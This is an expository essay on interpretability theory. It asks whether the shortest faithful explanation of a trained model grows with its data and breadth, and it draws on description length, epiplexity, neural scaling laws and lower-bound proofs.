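# Does the shortest faithful explanation of a trained model grow with its training data and breadth?

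## What counts as the shortest faithful explanation

A trained model is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers that no programmer chose. In a neural network, the kind of model behind present-day chatbots and image classifiers, these numbers are called weights, and each one sets how strongly one unit of the network influences another. Training starts with random weights, then repeatedly runs the network on examples and adjusts the weights in whatever direction would have slightly improved the output. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, say that the code for training a network to recognise objects in photographs is under 100 lines long, while the trained network has millions of weights.

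Interpretability research tries to explain what such networks do. A copy of a network's weights is always available as a complete description, because anyone with the copy and a computer can recompute every output exactly. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, took apart a language model with four layers and 67 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. At sixteen bits a weight, a copy of that model would run to about a billion ones and zeros, and hardly anybody would call it an explanation. Lillicrap and Kording observe that researchers can inspect every weight and every intermediate value in a network and still have no account of how it recognizes a cat, other than the weights themselves.

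People want an explanation that is shorter than the model but still predicts what the model does. Whether that explanation must get longer as the model trains on more data and more kinds of task depends a good deal on what "shorter" and "predicts" mean.

### Bits, tables and rules

The description length of a thing is the number of bits it takes to write that thing down in an agreed language. One bit settles one yes-or-no choice, so picking out one of N equally likely items takes log₂ N bits. Statisticians use description length to compare theories of a data set. They write a two-part code, which first states a model and then states the data with the model's help:

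L(data) = L(model) + L(data, given the model)

The best model has the smallest total. A model that is too simple leaves a long second part because the data often depart from it, and one that is too elaborate wastes bits in the first part. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to explanations of trained networks. The network's behaviour takes the place of the data and the explanation takes the place of the model, so the second part encodes the corrections needed wherever the explanation departs from the network.

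Addition modulo 113, for example, takes two whole numbers from 0 to 112, adds them, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 and 50 give 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Each answer is one of 113 values and takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8 bits, so the full table of answers is about 87,000 bits long. In a common programming language, the rule is `(a+b)%113`, which is nine characters, or 72 bits at eight bits a character. If a network answers every question correctly, the table and the rule both describe its behaviour exactly, but the table is about 1,200 times longer. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) study networks that learn the same task with 59 in place of 113. They class a check of every input as a null interpretation, one that provides no understanding of the network.

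Now suppose a network has only stored the pairs it saw in training and answers 0 to everything else. An explanation of this network is a list of those pairs. Each entry takes about 20 bits, 13.6 to locate the question among the 12,769 and 6.8 to state the answer. A thousand stored pairs take about 20,000 bits and two thousand take about 41,000, so the list grows in proportion to the data. The rule, by contrast, is 72 bits long whether the network saw a thousand examples or twelve thousand.

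Many networks presumably fall between these two. If a network follows the rule except at 100 arbitrary places, the shortest obvious explanation is the rule plus 100 exceptions, about 2,100 bits. Once exceptions fill a third of the table, writing out the whole table is shorter. In this example, then, whether the explanation grows with the data depends on whether more data bring more exceptions. If the exceptions are not arbitrary but follow a pattern, such as the network outputting 0 whenever the two numbers are equal, one extra clause covers them all. The explanation must also include the network's mistakes, because it describes the network rather than arithmetic.

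### The shortest program, and how much error to allow

Somebody may always find a shorter description than the best one so far. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it, with no limit on running time. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes this length by at most a constant that does not depend on the object. The constant matters less as descriptions get longer, which helps with a question about growth, but it can be larger than a short description. For example, a reader unfamiliar with the percent sign in code needs a definition of remainders first, and that definition may well be longer than the rule. Gauderis and colleagues treat the length of an explanation for people as partly subjective, because it depends on the reader's goals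 and prior knowledge.

No general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity. *Models, networks and algorithmic complexity* (2016) traces this to the halting problem. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever finish, so nobody can rule out all the shorter candidates by running them. Any reported length is therefore an upper bound on the shortest possible length. If reported lengths grow, the best known descriptions have grown, but showing that the shortest possible ones have also grown requires a separate argument.

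Length also depends on the error tolerance, which is how far a faithful explanation's predictions may depart from the model's. In the network with 100 exceptions, the bare rule is wrong on 0.8% of questions. With a tolerance of 1%, the explanation can omit the whole list of exceptions, which shortens it from 2,100 bits to 72. A model therefore has a curve of shortest lengths, one for each tolerance. *The memorization generalization spectrum and learning*, a forum post, defines such a curve for tasks, as the complexity of a program that performs the task within a stated error. For explanations, Gauderis and colleagues recommend fixing the tolerance first, then finding the shortest explanation that meets it. They can separate the two parts of the code because a trained network, unlike a noisy data set, can be inspected completely.

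Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured something close to this curve in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 very small transformers (the network design behind current language models) to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and then proved that each network reaches at least a certain accuracy. They measured a proof's length roughly by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it. Running a network on every possible input takes about 2⁴⁷ operations and establishes its true accuracy, 99.92% on average. A proof that uses the network's division into three internal pathways takes 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer, and still guarantees 95.31%. An even shorter proof, which relies more on the reverse-engineered mechanism, takes 2²¹ operations. That is a further sixteenfold reduction, but it lowers the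 guarantee by 25 percentage points, to 70.2%. These figures concern guaranteed accuracy rather than the match between individual outputs, so they are related to error tolerance as defined above but don't measure it directly. The tradeoff probably has a similar shape.

Even with a tolerance of zero, we still have to decide what an explanation must be faithful to. Gauderis and colleagues distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match as well. Bushnaq and colleagues show why matching outputs on known data is not enough. They consider inventing a separate component for each training input that gives the right output on that input and is switched off on all others. The resulting account reproduces the model perfectly on every training input, but it is effectively the lookup table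 again. It can be written without looking inside the model, and it is useless on new inputs.

To fix this, they require that the parts an explanation marks as irrelevant to an input can be removed in any combination without much change to the output. If that holds, the explanations of two inputs can be merged into one that covers both, and further merging can build towards an explanation of the whole model. Their own decomposition meets this requirement only partly. When they searched for the most damaging removals of supposedly irrelevant parts, the divergence between the original and altered predictions was 0.83 after about 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. They do not think complete robustness is necessary, but they say they do not know how much is.

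An explanation can also get longer if it must match a network's steps as well as its answers. Two networks that give identical answers to all 12,769 questions share one 72-bit account of their behaviour, but one may reach its answers by a roundabout method that takes pages to describe.

### The training recipe as a loophole

Any trained model can be described exactly with a short recipe: "run this training code on this data with this random seed." The recipe has to include the seed, which is the number the computer uses to generate its random choices. Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld (1990), in *Chaitin-Kolmogorov Complexity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, argued that random influences during learning add to the complexity of the function a network computes.

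Sometimes a short rule generates a large dataset, and then the whole recipe is short. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing system that learned from the rules of the game and its own practice matches, without any human games. The rules and the algorithm are both simple to describe, so the weights contain almost no information as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, even though they take up megabytes. Longer training would barely increase that amount, because the only change to the recipe would be a larger number of steps.

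If this recipe counted as an explanation, the answer to whether explanations grow would be rather uninformative. The recipe is also impractical, because using it means replaying the training. Finzi and colleagues adopt the usual estimates that training a network of N weights on D tokens (word fragments, for a language model) takes about 6ND operations, and that running the trained network takes about 2N per token. The first prediction from the recipe therefore takes about 3D times as many operations as a prediction from the weights, or three trillion times as many for a model trained on a trillion tokens. The reader could keep the weights after replaying the training, but they would still be unexplained.

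*Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (2021) describes a purer version of the trick. A search draws weights at random until it finds a network that fits the training examples. The random seed and the number of draws then identify that network. If a fraction P of all weight settings would fit, the search takes around 1/P draws, and writing down the number of draws takes around log₂(1/P) bits. Each extra bit in that number doubles the computation needed to reconstruct the network.

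So an explanation needs a limit on its running time as well as its length. Dowek (2023), in *Explanation*, reaches the same conclusion from logic. He first defines an explanation as an algorithm together with an input from which the algorithm derives the thing to explain. A weather forecast meets this definition, since a numerical program and sensor readings yield "19°C in Tokyo tomorrow", but nobody can trace the computation or learn from it why the temperature will be 19 and not 18. He concludes that the program must be small and run fast, and that an explanation is deeper the smaller and faster its program is. Finzi and colleagues build a time limit into the two-part code and call the length of its model part epiplexity, a measure of learnable structure.

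The choice of compute limit matters because a limit large enough to replay training lets the training recipe count as an explanation again. Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity this way, by encoding the training process and counting the compute for the replay toward the limit. That seems reasonable for measuring how much a model has learned from its data. For an explanation that somebody means to use, a more natural limit is the compute needed to run the model, or a small multiple of it.

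### Four quantities and three kinds of growth

Much of the disagreement about whether explanations get longer arises because some people measure the length of an account of everything a model does, while others measure the length of an account of a single behaviour, such as closing a bracket. Researchers studying single behaviours usually look for a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that reproduces the behaviour by itself. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats finding a minimal circuit as the first phase of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain networks from their internal workings, and assigning human-readable meanings to the circuit's parts as the second. Researchers generally report a circuit's size as its number of edges, or connections. A model could have a small circuit for every behaviour and still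 need a very long account overall because it has so many behaviours. If the circuits share parts, though, the full account could be shorter than the separate accounts of each circuit added together.

Counting parts in a human-readable notation gives another quantity. The parts are usually features, which are directions in the network's internal activity that each stand for one recognisable property of the input. Researchers train an auxiliary network, called a sparse autoencoder, to produce a long list of features (a feature dictionary) and rebuild each internal state from a few of them. The number of active entries differs from a length in bits, because naming an entry takes more bits in a larger dictionary. Naming one takes 10 bits in a dictionary of a thousand and 20 bits in a dictionary of a million, so an account with twenty active features grows from 200 bits to 400 although its count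 stays the same. Describing the dictionary itself takes further bits. *Interpretability as Compression* points out that if researchers optimise only for accurate rebuilding and few active entries, they will favour extremely wide dictionaries. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that the same activity can break down into features in more than one way, so any count depends partly on the method used rather than on the model.

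The effort of finding an explanation is separate from all of these. In an interview with Filan (*Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, 2025), Gross explained that he calls a proof compact if it is quick to check, and that he does not count the time someone spends studying the network beforehand. A short explanation could therefore exist without anyone having a way to find it. An explanation that can be found may also be unreadable. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes explanations that are written in a formal language and may be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use them to estimate the network's behaviour.

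In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of forum notes, Bushnaq calls concern with the trade-off between precision and length premature. He compares himself, faced with GPT-4's ability to talk, to a 17th-century scholar faced with a Toyota Corolla, who needs a basic grasp of combustion engines rather than a description of every plate and cable. His complaint about priorities is fair, though in the terms above it can also be read as a request for a short account at a generous tolerance. In their paper, Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a decomposition with adjustable resolution, from short, simplified accounts to long ones that recover the model's full performance. They also concede that their method minimises a description of the weights used on each input, which is only a stand-in for a description of the computation.

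"Growth" is ambiguous too, since a model may have more training data, a greater breadth of tasks, or more weights. Modular addition shows how these can affect the length of the explanation differently. More data means more pairs from the same table, and the rule stays nine characters long. More breadth might mean adding subtraction, multiplication and a hundred unrelated operations, each of which adds a line unless a common principle covers several at once. A larger network has a longer list of weights, but the shortest account of its behaviour doesn't change if its answers are the same.

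Lillicrap and Kording expect breadth to lengthen the explanation more than the amount of training data does. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose, so a large number of cases need not mean a long explanation. For Go, no one knows a compact way to state how good a position is. They reason that a system with human-level ability across many tasks should be less compressible than one that only plays Go or only recognises images, because most of what it has to store consists of peculiarities of the world, such as the fact that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. This is a conjecture from examples, and it leaves open how much different tasks have in common. It is also hard to test on the largest models, because developers tend to increase data, breadth and size together, so any of the three could be the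 reason a newer model needs a longer explanation.

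## How much structure a learner takes from more data

Theorists can calculate how much structure there is to learn as a stream of data gets longer, while holding everything else fixed. If the amount of structure levels off, a network trained on the stream runs out of structure to learn, and an explanation of the network can stop growing too.

### Three growth rates

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, measure what a stream has to offer by its predictive information, the number of bits that the observations so far provide about everything still to come. They start from entropy, the average number of bits that the best possible code needs to record a stretch of the stream. For D observations, the entropy has two parts:

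H(D) = h·D + I(D)

The first part is new randomness. Each observation adds the same amount of it, and it doesn't help predict the next observation. The second part, I(D), is the predictive information. This is because the random parts cancel when we subtract the joint entropy of the past and future from the sum of their separate entropies, which leaves only the structure they share. I(D) always grows more slowly than D, so the useful fraction of the data shrinks towards zero as the stream gets longer.

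I(D) can stay finite as a stream grows longer. It does so for a signal that repeats with a fixed period, because the pattern and the current position in it determine everything that follows. It also does so when each observation depends only on the one before. If such a stream has eight possible states, the latest observation supplies at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits about the future, however many observations came before it.

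I(D) grows logarithmically, as I(D) ≈ (K/2) log₂ D, when the stream follows a rule with a fixed number K of unknown parameters. A coin with an unknown bias has K = 1. The error in an estimate of the bias shrinks roughly as 1/√D, so a million tosses determine the bias to about one part in a thousand, or ten binary digits. Increasing the total to ten million tosses adds fewer than two digits.

Growth is much faster when no fixed list of parameters is enough. Suppose an observer wants to learn how some measurement is distributed and knows only that the distribution is a smooth curve. A few observations show roughly where the peak is, and more observations reveal finer detail. For a simple case of this kind, *Complexity Through Nonextensivity*, by Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, shows that the amount to learn grows as √D, the square root of the amount of data. A hundred times as much data then brings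 ten times as much to learn, and this growth has no limit.

Bialek and colleagues illustrate the three rates with simulated chains of a billion spins, each of which points up or down. In one chain, neighbouring spins influence each other with a constant strength, and I(D) is constant. In another, the simulation redraws the strength at random every 400,000 spins, so an observer has one number to estimate in each stretch, and I(D) grows logarithmically. In the last chain, distant spins also influence each other, with random strengths that tend to weaken with distance. An observer can detect fainter influences in longer stretches, and I(D) follows a power law. The total entropy rises in a nearly straight line for all three chains, so the difference shows up only after subtracting h·D.

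Data and breadth have very different effects in the logarithmic case. With a thousand parameters and a million observations, I(D) is about 10,000 bits. Doubling the observations adds 500 bits. A second, unrelated task with a thousand parameters and a million observations of its own adds about 10,000 more.

A learner that makes full use of its data must retain at least I(D) bits about them. Predictive information is therefore a lower limit on the length of an exact description of an ideal learner, at least on average over the streams it might have seen. A real network can fall below this limit by missing some of the structure, or rise above it by memorising chance details of its training set.

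Language seems to belong to the power-law class. Bialek and colleagues point out that spelling helps a reader predict the rest of a long word, that grammar ties words together, and that the first few pages of a book give clues to the subject of the last. They add that Shannon's experiment on how well people predict English text shows power-law behaviour. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from word frequencies and deduces the power laws seen in training language models. One step is the hypothesis that the entropy of text contains a power-law term, and the paper leaves open why language should have one.

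### Epiplexity

Predictive information is defined for an observer with unlimited computation, and for some data this assumption makes a large difference. A cryptographic random-number generator expands a short seed into a long string of digits. An observer with unlimited computation could try every seed, find the right one and predict the rest of the string, but to any practical observer the digits look random.

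Epiplexity takes the limit into account. Given data X and a time limit T, Finzi and colleagues consider every program P that can, within T steps, both assign a probability to X and generate samples of the same kind. They choose the program that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

This is a two-part code. Its total length is the program's length, |P|, plus the average length of the data given the program. The epiplexity of X is the length of the program that minimizes this total. For the digits from the random-number generator, it is close to zero, because no program that runs in a feasible time compresses them noticeably better than one that treats them as random.

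With unlimited compute, epiplexity can't shrink as a dataset gets longer, because the bits saved by a more detailed program add up over more data. A refinement that saves 0.01 bits a token saves ten million bits on a billion tokens and ten billion bits on a trillion. If stating the refinement takes a billion bits, it is worth including only for the larger dataset. It is much harder to prove how fast epiplexity grows. Finzi and colleagues prove, from standard cryptographic assumptions, that data sources exist whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their size. They note that logarithmic growth is far slower than the power laws of natural data.

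### The area under the loss curve

Nobody can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues restrict the search to neural networks. They use a method called prequential coding to estimate how many bits it takes to describe a network's training. Counting the bits in the network's weights would overstate what it has learned, especially for a large network with little training data.

A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first token using the network's predictions, which takes log₂ 1/p bits if the network gave that token probability p. Both then train their copies on the token, so the copies stay identical, and they repeat this for each remaining token. At the end, the receiver has both the data and the trained network. The number of bits sent for each token is the network's loss on it, so the total length of the message is the area under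 the loss curve.

The number of bits needed to describe the trained network can be estimated as the area under the loss curve and above its final value. This is the number of bits needed to encode the training data as the network learns, minus the number the final network would have needed for the same data. If the loss falls in a straight line from 5 bits a token to 3 over a million tokens, the estimate is a million bits. The area is small for pure noise, because the loss never falls, and for a trivial pattern, because the loss falls almost at once.

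For language models, a standard formula for the loss has a constant, a term that shrinks with the number of weights, and a term (D/D₀)^(−β) that shrinks with the number of training tokens D. In a large enough network only the last term matters, and the area follows in two lines:

S = ∫₀ᴰ [(u/D₀)^(−β) − (D/D₀)^(−β)] du

S = D₀^β · D^(1−β)/(1−β) − D₀^β · D^(1−β) = [β/(1−β)] · D₀^β · D^(1−β)

Finzi and colleagues take their constants for language, β = 0.285 and D₀ = 1.49 billion tokens, from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who fitted the formula to a large set of training runs. For a trillion tokens, the formula gives about 90 billion bits of structure, or 11 gigabytes. This is 0.09 bits per token, while about 2.7 bits per token remain unpredictable. With ten trillion tokens, the structure is 5.2 times as large (10^0.715 ≈ 5.2), but the structure per token falls by roughly half.

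The growth rate depends only on β, which comes from a curve fit and could change if the curve were refit. The table shows the effect of two hypothetical refits for language, along with the values that Finzi and colleagues use for images and video.

| Data | β | Total structure after ten times the data | Structure per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, if a refit gave a lower β | 0.20 | 6.3 times | 63% of before |
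| Language, as fitted | 0.285 | 5.2 times | 52% |
| Language, if a refit gave a higher β | 0.35 | 4.5 times | 45% |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.399 | 4.0 times | 40% |
| Video | 0.718 | 1.9 times | 19% |

A refit would probably also change D₀, and therefore the total. With D₀ unchanged, a β of 0.35 would lower the figure for a trillion tokens from 90 to 80 billion bits. The fits for images look less reliable than the one for language. For 16 × 16 images, β is 0.82, well above the values for both smaller and larger images, for no obvious reason.

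Bialek and colleagues had already shown that an ideal learner's excess loss over a perfect predictor is the rate at which its predictive information grows. They use the area between the loss curve and the perfect predictor's loss, rather than the final loss, which changes the power law's constant factor but not its exponent. In a problem with K parameters, the excess loss falls as 1/D, so β is 1 and the area grows logarithmically. The fitted β for language is far below 1, which is further evidence that language belongs to the power-law class, at least over the range of the fit.

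All of this assumes plentiful compute. Finzi and colleagues derive that when compute is scarce and the dataset is fixed, structure grows as compute to the power 0.19, so ten times the compute yields only about 1.5 times the structure.

They also warn that the prequential estimate is not a strict upper bound. It is the difference between two code lengths, either of which may be longer than necessary, and if the subtracted one is too long, the estimate is too small. The argument behind the subtraction also shows only that a program of about the estimated length exists, not that it runs within the time limit.

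A more rigorous alternative, requential coding, uses two networks. A teacher learns from the real data, and a student learns from text that the teacher generates. The receiver rebuilds the student from a code that needs few bits wherever the student's predictions already resemble the teacher's. The code's total length is roughly the sum of the differences between the two networks' predictions throughout training. *Requential Coding* (2026) puts the computation needed to measure this length at about 2.33 times that of ordinary training, if the teacher and student have the same design.

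Prequential estimates are typically several times larger than requential ones, so the 90 billion bits above may be several times too high. The two methods mostly agree on which datasets have more structure, but establishing the growth rate would also require the ratio between their estimates to stay roughly constant as the data increase.

### Text, chess and images

Finzi and colleagues used requential coding, with networks of up to 160 million weights, to compare 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. The images contained the most information overall, but more than 99% of it was randomness, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. Structure made up a tiny fraction of the total in all three.

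Their estimates from scaling laws are also highest for language and lowest for images. By the formula above, a trillion tokens of 32 × 32 images hold about 5 billion bits of structure, roughly an eighteenth of the amount for language. Even a hundred trillion image tokens would hold slightly less structure than a trillion tokens of text. On this measure, the kind of data can matter more than a hundredfold difference in quantity.

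The format and selection of the data also affect how much structure a network learns. Finzi and colleagues trained some networks on chess games recorded as the moves followed by the final board, and others on the same games with the board first. Putting the board first forces a network to work backwards from the position to the moves. This order gave higher epiplexity, and after further training the networks trained on it were also better at judging which side was ahead. In a language model with 1.3 billion weights, favouring the parts of a text collection where loss was currently falling fastest gave higher epiplexity than ordinary sampling.

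These comparisons provide less evidence about breadth because they measure text, chess and images separately. They don't show whether a network that learned all three would need the sum of the three amounts, or much less because the tasks share structure.

### Skills in order of frequency

Epiplexity measures how much a network has learned without identifying what it has learned. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that a network's abilities consist of separate skills, such as recalling a fact or continuing a numbered list. It might be possible to list these skills, which they call quanta. In their model, a network either has a skill or lacks it, and it first acquires the skills that are useful most often.

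They assume that the frequency of the kth skill follows a power law, p_k ∝ k^(−(1+α)), and that a network needs some minimum number τ of relevant examples to learn a skill. In D training examples, about D·p_k are relevant to skill k. The last skill that the network learns, number n, is the one for which D·p_n = τ, so

n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(1+α))

With α = 0.4 and τ = 100, a million examples are enough for about 320 skills, which cover 92% of predictions. Ten million are enough for about 1,660 skills, which cover 96%. The list of skills becomes about five times as long, and the share of predictions it misses halves.

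Once a network has learned n skills, the skills it has not learned account for a share of predictions proportional to n^(−α), so the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). In the notation of the loss formula, β = α/(1+α), so 1−β = 1/(1+α). Neither paper compares the two derivations, but together they show that the number of skills and the estimated epiplexity both grow as D^(1−β). If every skill took about the same number of bits to describe, the description of all the learned skills would grow in proportion to the epiplexity. The match is a consistency check rather than independent evidence, because both exponents come from the same loss curve.

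Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. Each input specified one subtask and contained 100 binary digits, and the network had to say whether the sum of three particular digits was odd or even. The networks learned each subtask rather suddenly, but their average performance over all the subtasks improved smoothly. The number of subtasks learned grew approximately as D^(1/(1+α)), as predicted. But with α = 0.4, the loss fell with training steps to the power of about −0.45, rather than the predicted −0.29, because the networks learned rare subtasks faster than expected.

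The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a small language model predicted well, and grouped together those that would change the model's weights in similar ways during training. Many groups corresponded to a recognisable skill, such as putting a comma after an opening phrase about time. Group sizes fell with an exponent of about −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08. They estimated the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, and on the artificial problem, where the true exponent was −1.4, the method gave about −1.1.

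The prediction of −1.08 uses α = 0.083, estimated from how loss fell with model size in the Pythia language models. If this value is right, the number of skills grows as D^0.92, and ten times the data brings 8.4 times as many skills rather than 5.2. Some of the discrepancy probably arises because some fits subtract a constant for the loss that no model can remove and others don't. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from many studies and judged them too messy to support or contradict their model.

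Under the quantization model, an explanation that lists only the n most frequent skills misses at most a share of predictions proportional to n^(−α), however many more skills the network has. For a fixed error tolerance, the list therefore eventually stops growing, even if training data increase forever. But with α = 0.4, halving the permitted error takes nearly six times as many skills. Explaining what each new model can do that its predecessor could not requires an increasingly strict tolerance, because each improvement is smaller than the last.

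### What could break the power law

Both growth formulas assume a power law that continues beyond the fitted data. For the quantization model, this means an endless supply of rarer skills. The artificial problem has only 500 skills, so more data add nothing once a network has learned them all. Whether language has such a limit is unknown, and the fitted curves don't show where it would be.

The power law seems to depend on the data. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses measurable properties of text, including how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, to predict the exponent for data. The prediction matches the loss curves of trained models. *Do Quantum Models Scale Like LLMs?* (2026) found that, for models trained on data from quantum physics, a power law described the loss accurately near a critical point, where such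 systems have structure at many scales. A developer who moves from web text to a very different source therefore may not keep the same β. Network design may also matter. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) extends the quantization model to argue that designs able to express more kinds of computation can improve faster with scale.

The data also have to be new. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the quantization model to training on repeated text, and notes that repetition doesn't create new rare skills. In that version, the amount of distinct text and the number of weights jointly limit how many skills a network can learn. A developer who runs out of new text could keep training without adding much to the list of skills, although the network might memorise more of the text.

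The assumption that skills are separate and simply add up is less secure. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the quantization model largely ignores how skills depend on one another and combine. Michaud and colleagues raise the same concern and suggest that a hierarchy might be more realistic than a list. If a thousand skills are combinations of fifty components, an explanation can describe the components once and then briefly state how each skill combines them. The explanation would still get longer with more data, but perhaps much more slowly than the number of skills grows.

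Michaud and colleagues also acknowledge that scaling might change what a network learns rather than add to it. A network could then replace many separate skills with one general method and need a shorter explanation. Finzi and colleagues produced a similar drop in length with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that follows a simple rule. With enough compute, a short program became better than a long one. The researchers consider such cases uncommon and expect more compute to reveal more structure in natural data.

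## Proofs that a complete explanation cannot be short

An explanation good enough to recompute everything a model does can run as a program in the model's place. It therefore can't be shorter than the shortest program with the same behaviour, apart from a constant that depends on the language. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) gives a version of this as a lemma: any explanation with a lower Kolmogorov complexity than the model must be wrong somewhere. Here "the model" means the function the network computes, not its list of weights, so a network with a million weights that adds modulo 113 without error still has a perfect explanation of 72 bits.

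### A floor for one answer

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, connect the length of an explanation to how well the model performs. Their model receives an input x and gives a probability Q(y|x) to each possible output y. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed interpreting program can compute those probabilities from it to any desired precision. For every input and output, they prove that

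log₂ 1/Q(y|x) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Here ℓ is the length in bits of an explanation of what the model does on input x, and C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y given x. The first term is the log-perplexity, which is small when the model gives the output a high probability. The constant c is the same for all models, inputs and outputs. The inequality also holds on average over the inputs and outputs that occur in use.

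The proof uses the explanation to build a program that prints y from x. It places all the possible outputs along a line from 0 to 1 and gives each one a segment as long as its probability. A binary fraction with at most four digits more than log₂ 1/Q(y|x) can then identify the segment for y. The program consists of the explanation, this fraction and a fixed decoder, which uses the explanation to work out where the segments lie and the fraction to find y. No program that prints y from x is shorter than C(y|x). The term 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) accounts for the digits that mark where the explanation ends and the fraction begins.

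Suppose a user asks for a particular poem whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long, and the model recites it with probability one half. The log-perplexity is one bit, so an explanation of this response needs about 980 bits, or 140 characters at seven bits each, ignoring the constant. If a worse model gave the poem a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰⁰, an explanation of the same response could be about 580 bits long.

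Suzuki and Wang conclude that four things cannot all hold at once: a complex environment, a model that performs well in it, a completely faithful explanation, and an explanation people can understand. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness in most applications, and they want AI governance to assume that explanations will stay incomplete. To show how much is too much for a person to read, they calculate that someone reading day and night would read about 4 billion bits of English a year. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 28 billion bits even at four bits a weight.

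However, their theorem doesn't show that an explanation of such a model needs close to 28 billion bits. A program can always contain the answer and print it, so C(y|x) is never much more than the length of the answer. For a reply of 3,000 characters, which takes under three minutes to read, the lower bound is at most about 21,000 bits.

As Suzuki and Wang note, an explanation of the whole model must be at least as long as the explanation for any single input, up to a constant. The lower bound for the whole model is therefore the largest bound for any one answer, not the sum over all answers. A model that recites a thousand unrelated poems of 1,000 bits each has the same lower bound as a model that recites one, although a complete explanation of it needs about a million bits. When answers are short, the bound is very weak. If a network had memorised an arbitrary table of answers to the 12,769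 questions in the modular addition example, describing its behaviour would take 87,000 bits, but the lower bound would be under seven bits.

The constant can weaken the bound further. In the published proof, it is negative and includes three times the length of the interpreting program. This hardly matters for a small formal interpreter, but an explanation written for people relies on a great deal of background knowledge, and a program with that knowledge would be enormous. The bound could then be below zero for any answer of ordinary length.

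### From one answer to many tasks

The explanation only has to be as long as the difference between C(y|x) and the log-perplexity, and for some outputs that difference is zero. If an output is a random choice among a billion equally likely strings, stating it takes about 30 bits, and even a perfect model has a log-perplexity of about 30 bits. Suzuki and Wang show that the bound becomes useless if entropy replaces Kolmogorov complexity, because the average log-perplexity is never below the entropy. They also prove that the difference can be arbitrarily large, but their example is an environment whose only correct output is a long incompressible string. They acknowledge that the complexity of real environments is a hypothesis, which nobody can confirm by calculation. Their evidence is that text generation did not perform well until large language models arrived.

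To get a claim about breadth, we can treat a list of n questions as one input and the list of answers as one output. Suzuki and Wang don't state this version, but the same proof gives

Σ log₂ 1/Q(yᵢ|xᵢ) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y₁…yₙ | x₁…xₙ) + c′

where ℓ is now the length of one explanation that covers every question. The model with a thousand poems now has a floor of about a million bits, as it should.

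In this form, the lower bound rises with breadth if no short program can compute the new tasks' answers from the questions and the old answers, and the model gets the new answers right. If the new tasks follow the same rule as the old ones, the right-hand side barely changes. If the model does badly on the new tasks, the extra log-perplexity offsets the increase and the explanation needn't grow.

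More data has a similar effect. For a stream of D observations, the expected complexity is roughly the entropy, h·D + I(D), while a model that has learned everything there is to learn has a total log-perplexity of about h·D. The difference, I(D), is the predictive information of Bialek and colleagues, which may level off, grow logarithmically or follow a power law. The inequality allows all three, so any claim that the lower bound rises must be based on facts about the data.

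Kolmogorov complexity also has no time limit, which lowers the minimum length of an explanation. A short program can find the best move in any Go position by searching every continuation, so perfect play has very low Kolmogorov complexity, although nobody could ever run the search. The training recipe counts as a short explanation for the same reason. Suzuki and Wang leave time limits to future work.

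They also leave out explanations that are only approximately faithful, but their theorem covers many of these. An approximate explanation that gives its own output probabilities is a completely faithful explanation of a slightly different model, and the inequality applies to that model. The lower bound on the explanation's length then falls by one bit for every extra bit of log-perplexity that the user accepts.

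An exact description can also be long for trivial reasons. Suzuki and Wang take a simple distribution and move a tiny amount of probability to an output that only a very long program can specify. An exact description has to identify that output, but a short description that ignores the change predicts almost as well. Their result does not suggest that partial explanations must fail.

### The cost of a stand-alone explanation

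*Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, sets a minimum length for an explanation that covers many answers together. It defines behaviour as a finite record of inputs and outputs. The explanation must produce outputs from inputs, and somebody must be able to check it, without access to the original model. The paper proves that anyone can convert an exact explanation of this kind into a simulator for the recorded behaviour. The explanation can therefore be shorter than the shortest program that gives the same outputs only by a constant coding overhead.

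The paper counts everything a user needs to apply and check the explanation toward its length. This includes the visible rule, decoders, adapters that convert inputs into the form the rule uses and convert its outputs back, selectors that determine which part of the explanation applies where, corrections for remaining errors, and a certificate for checking the result.

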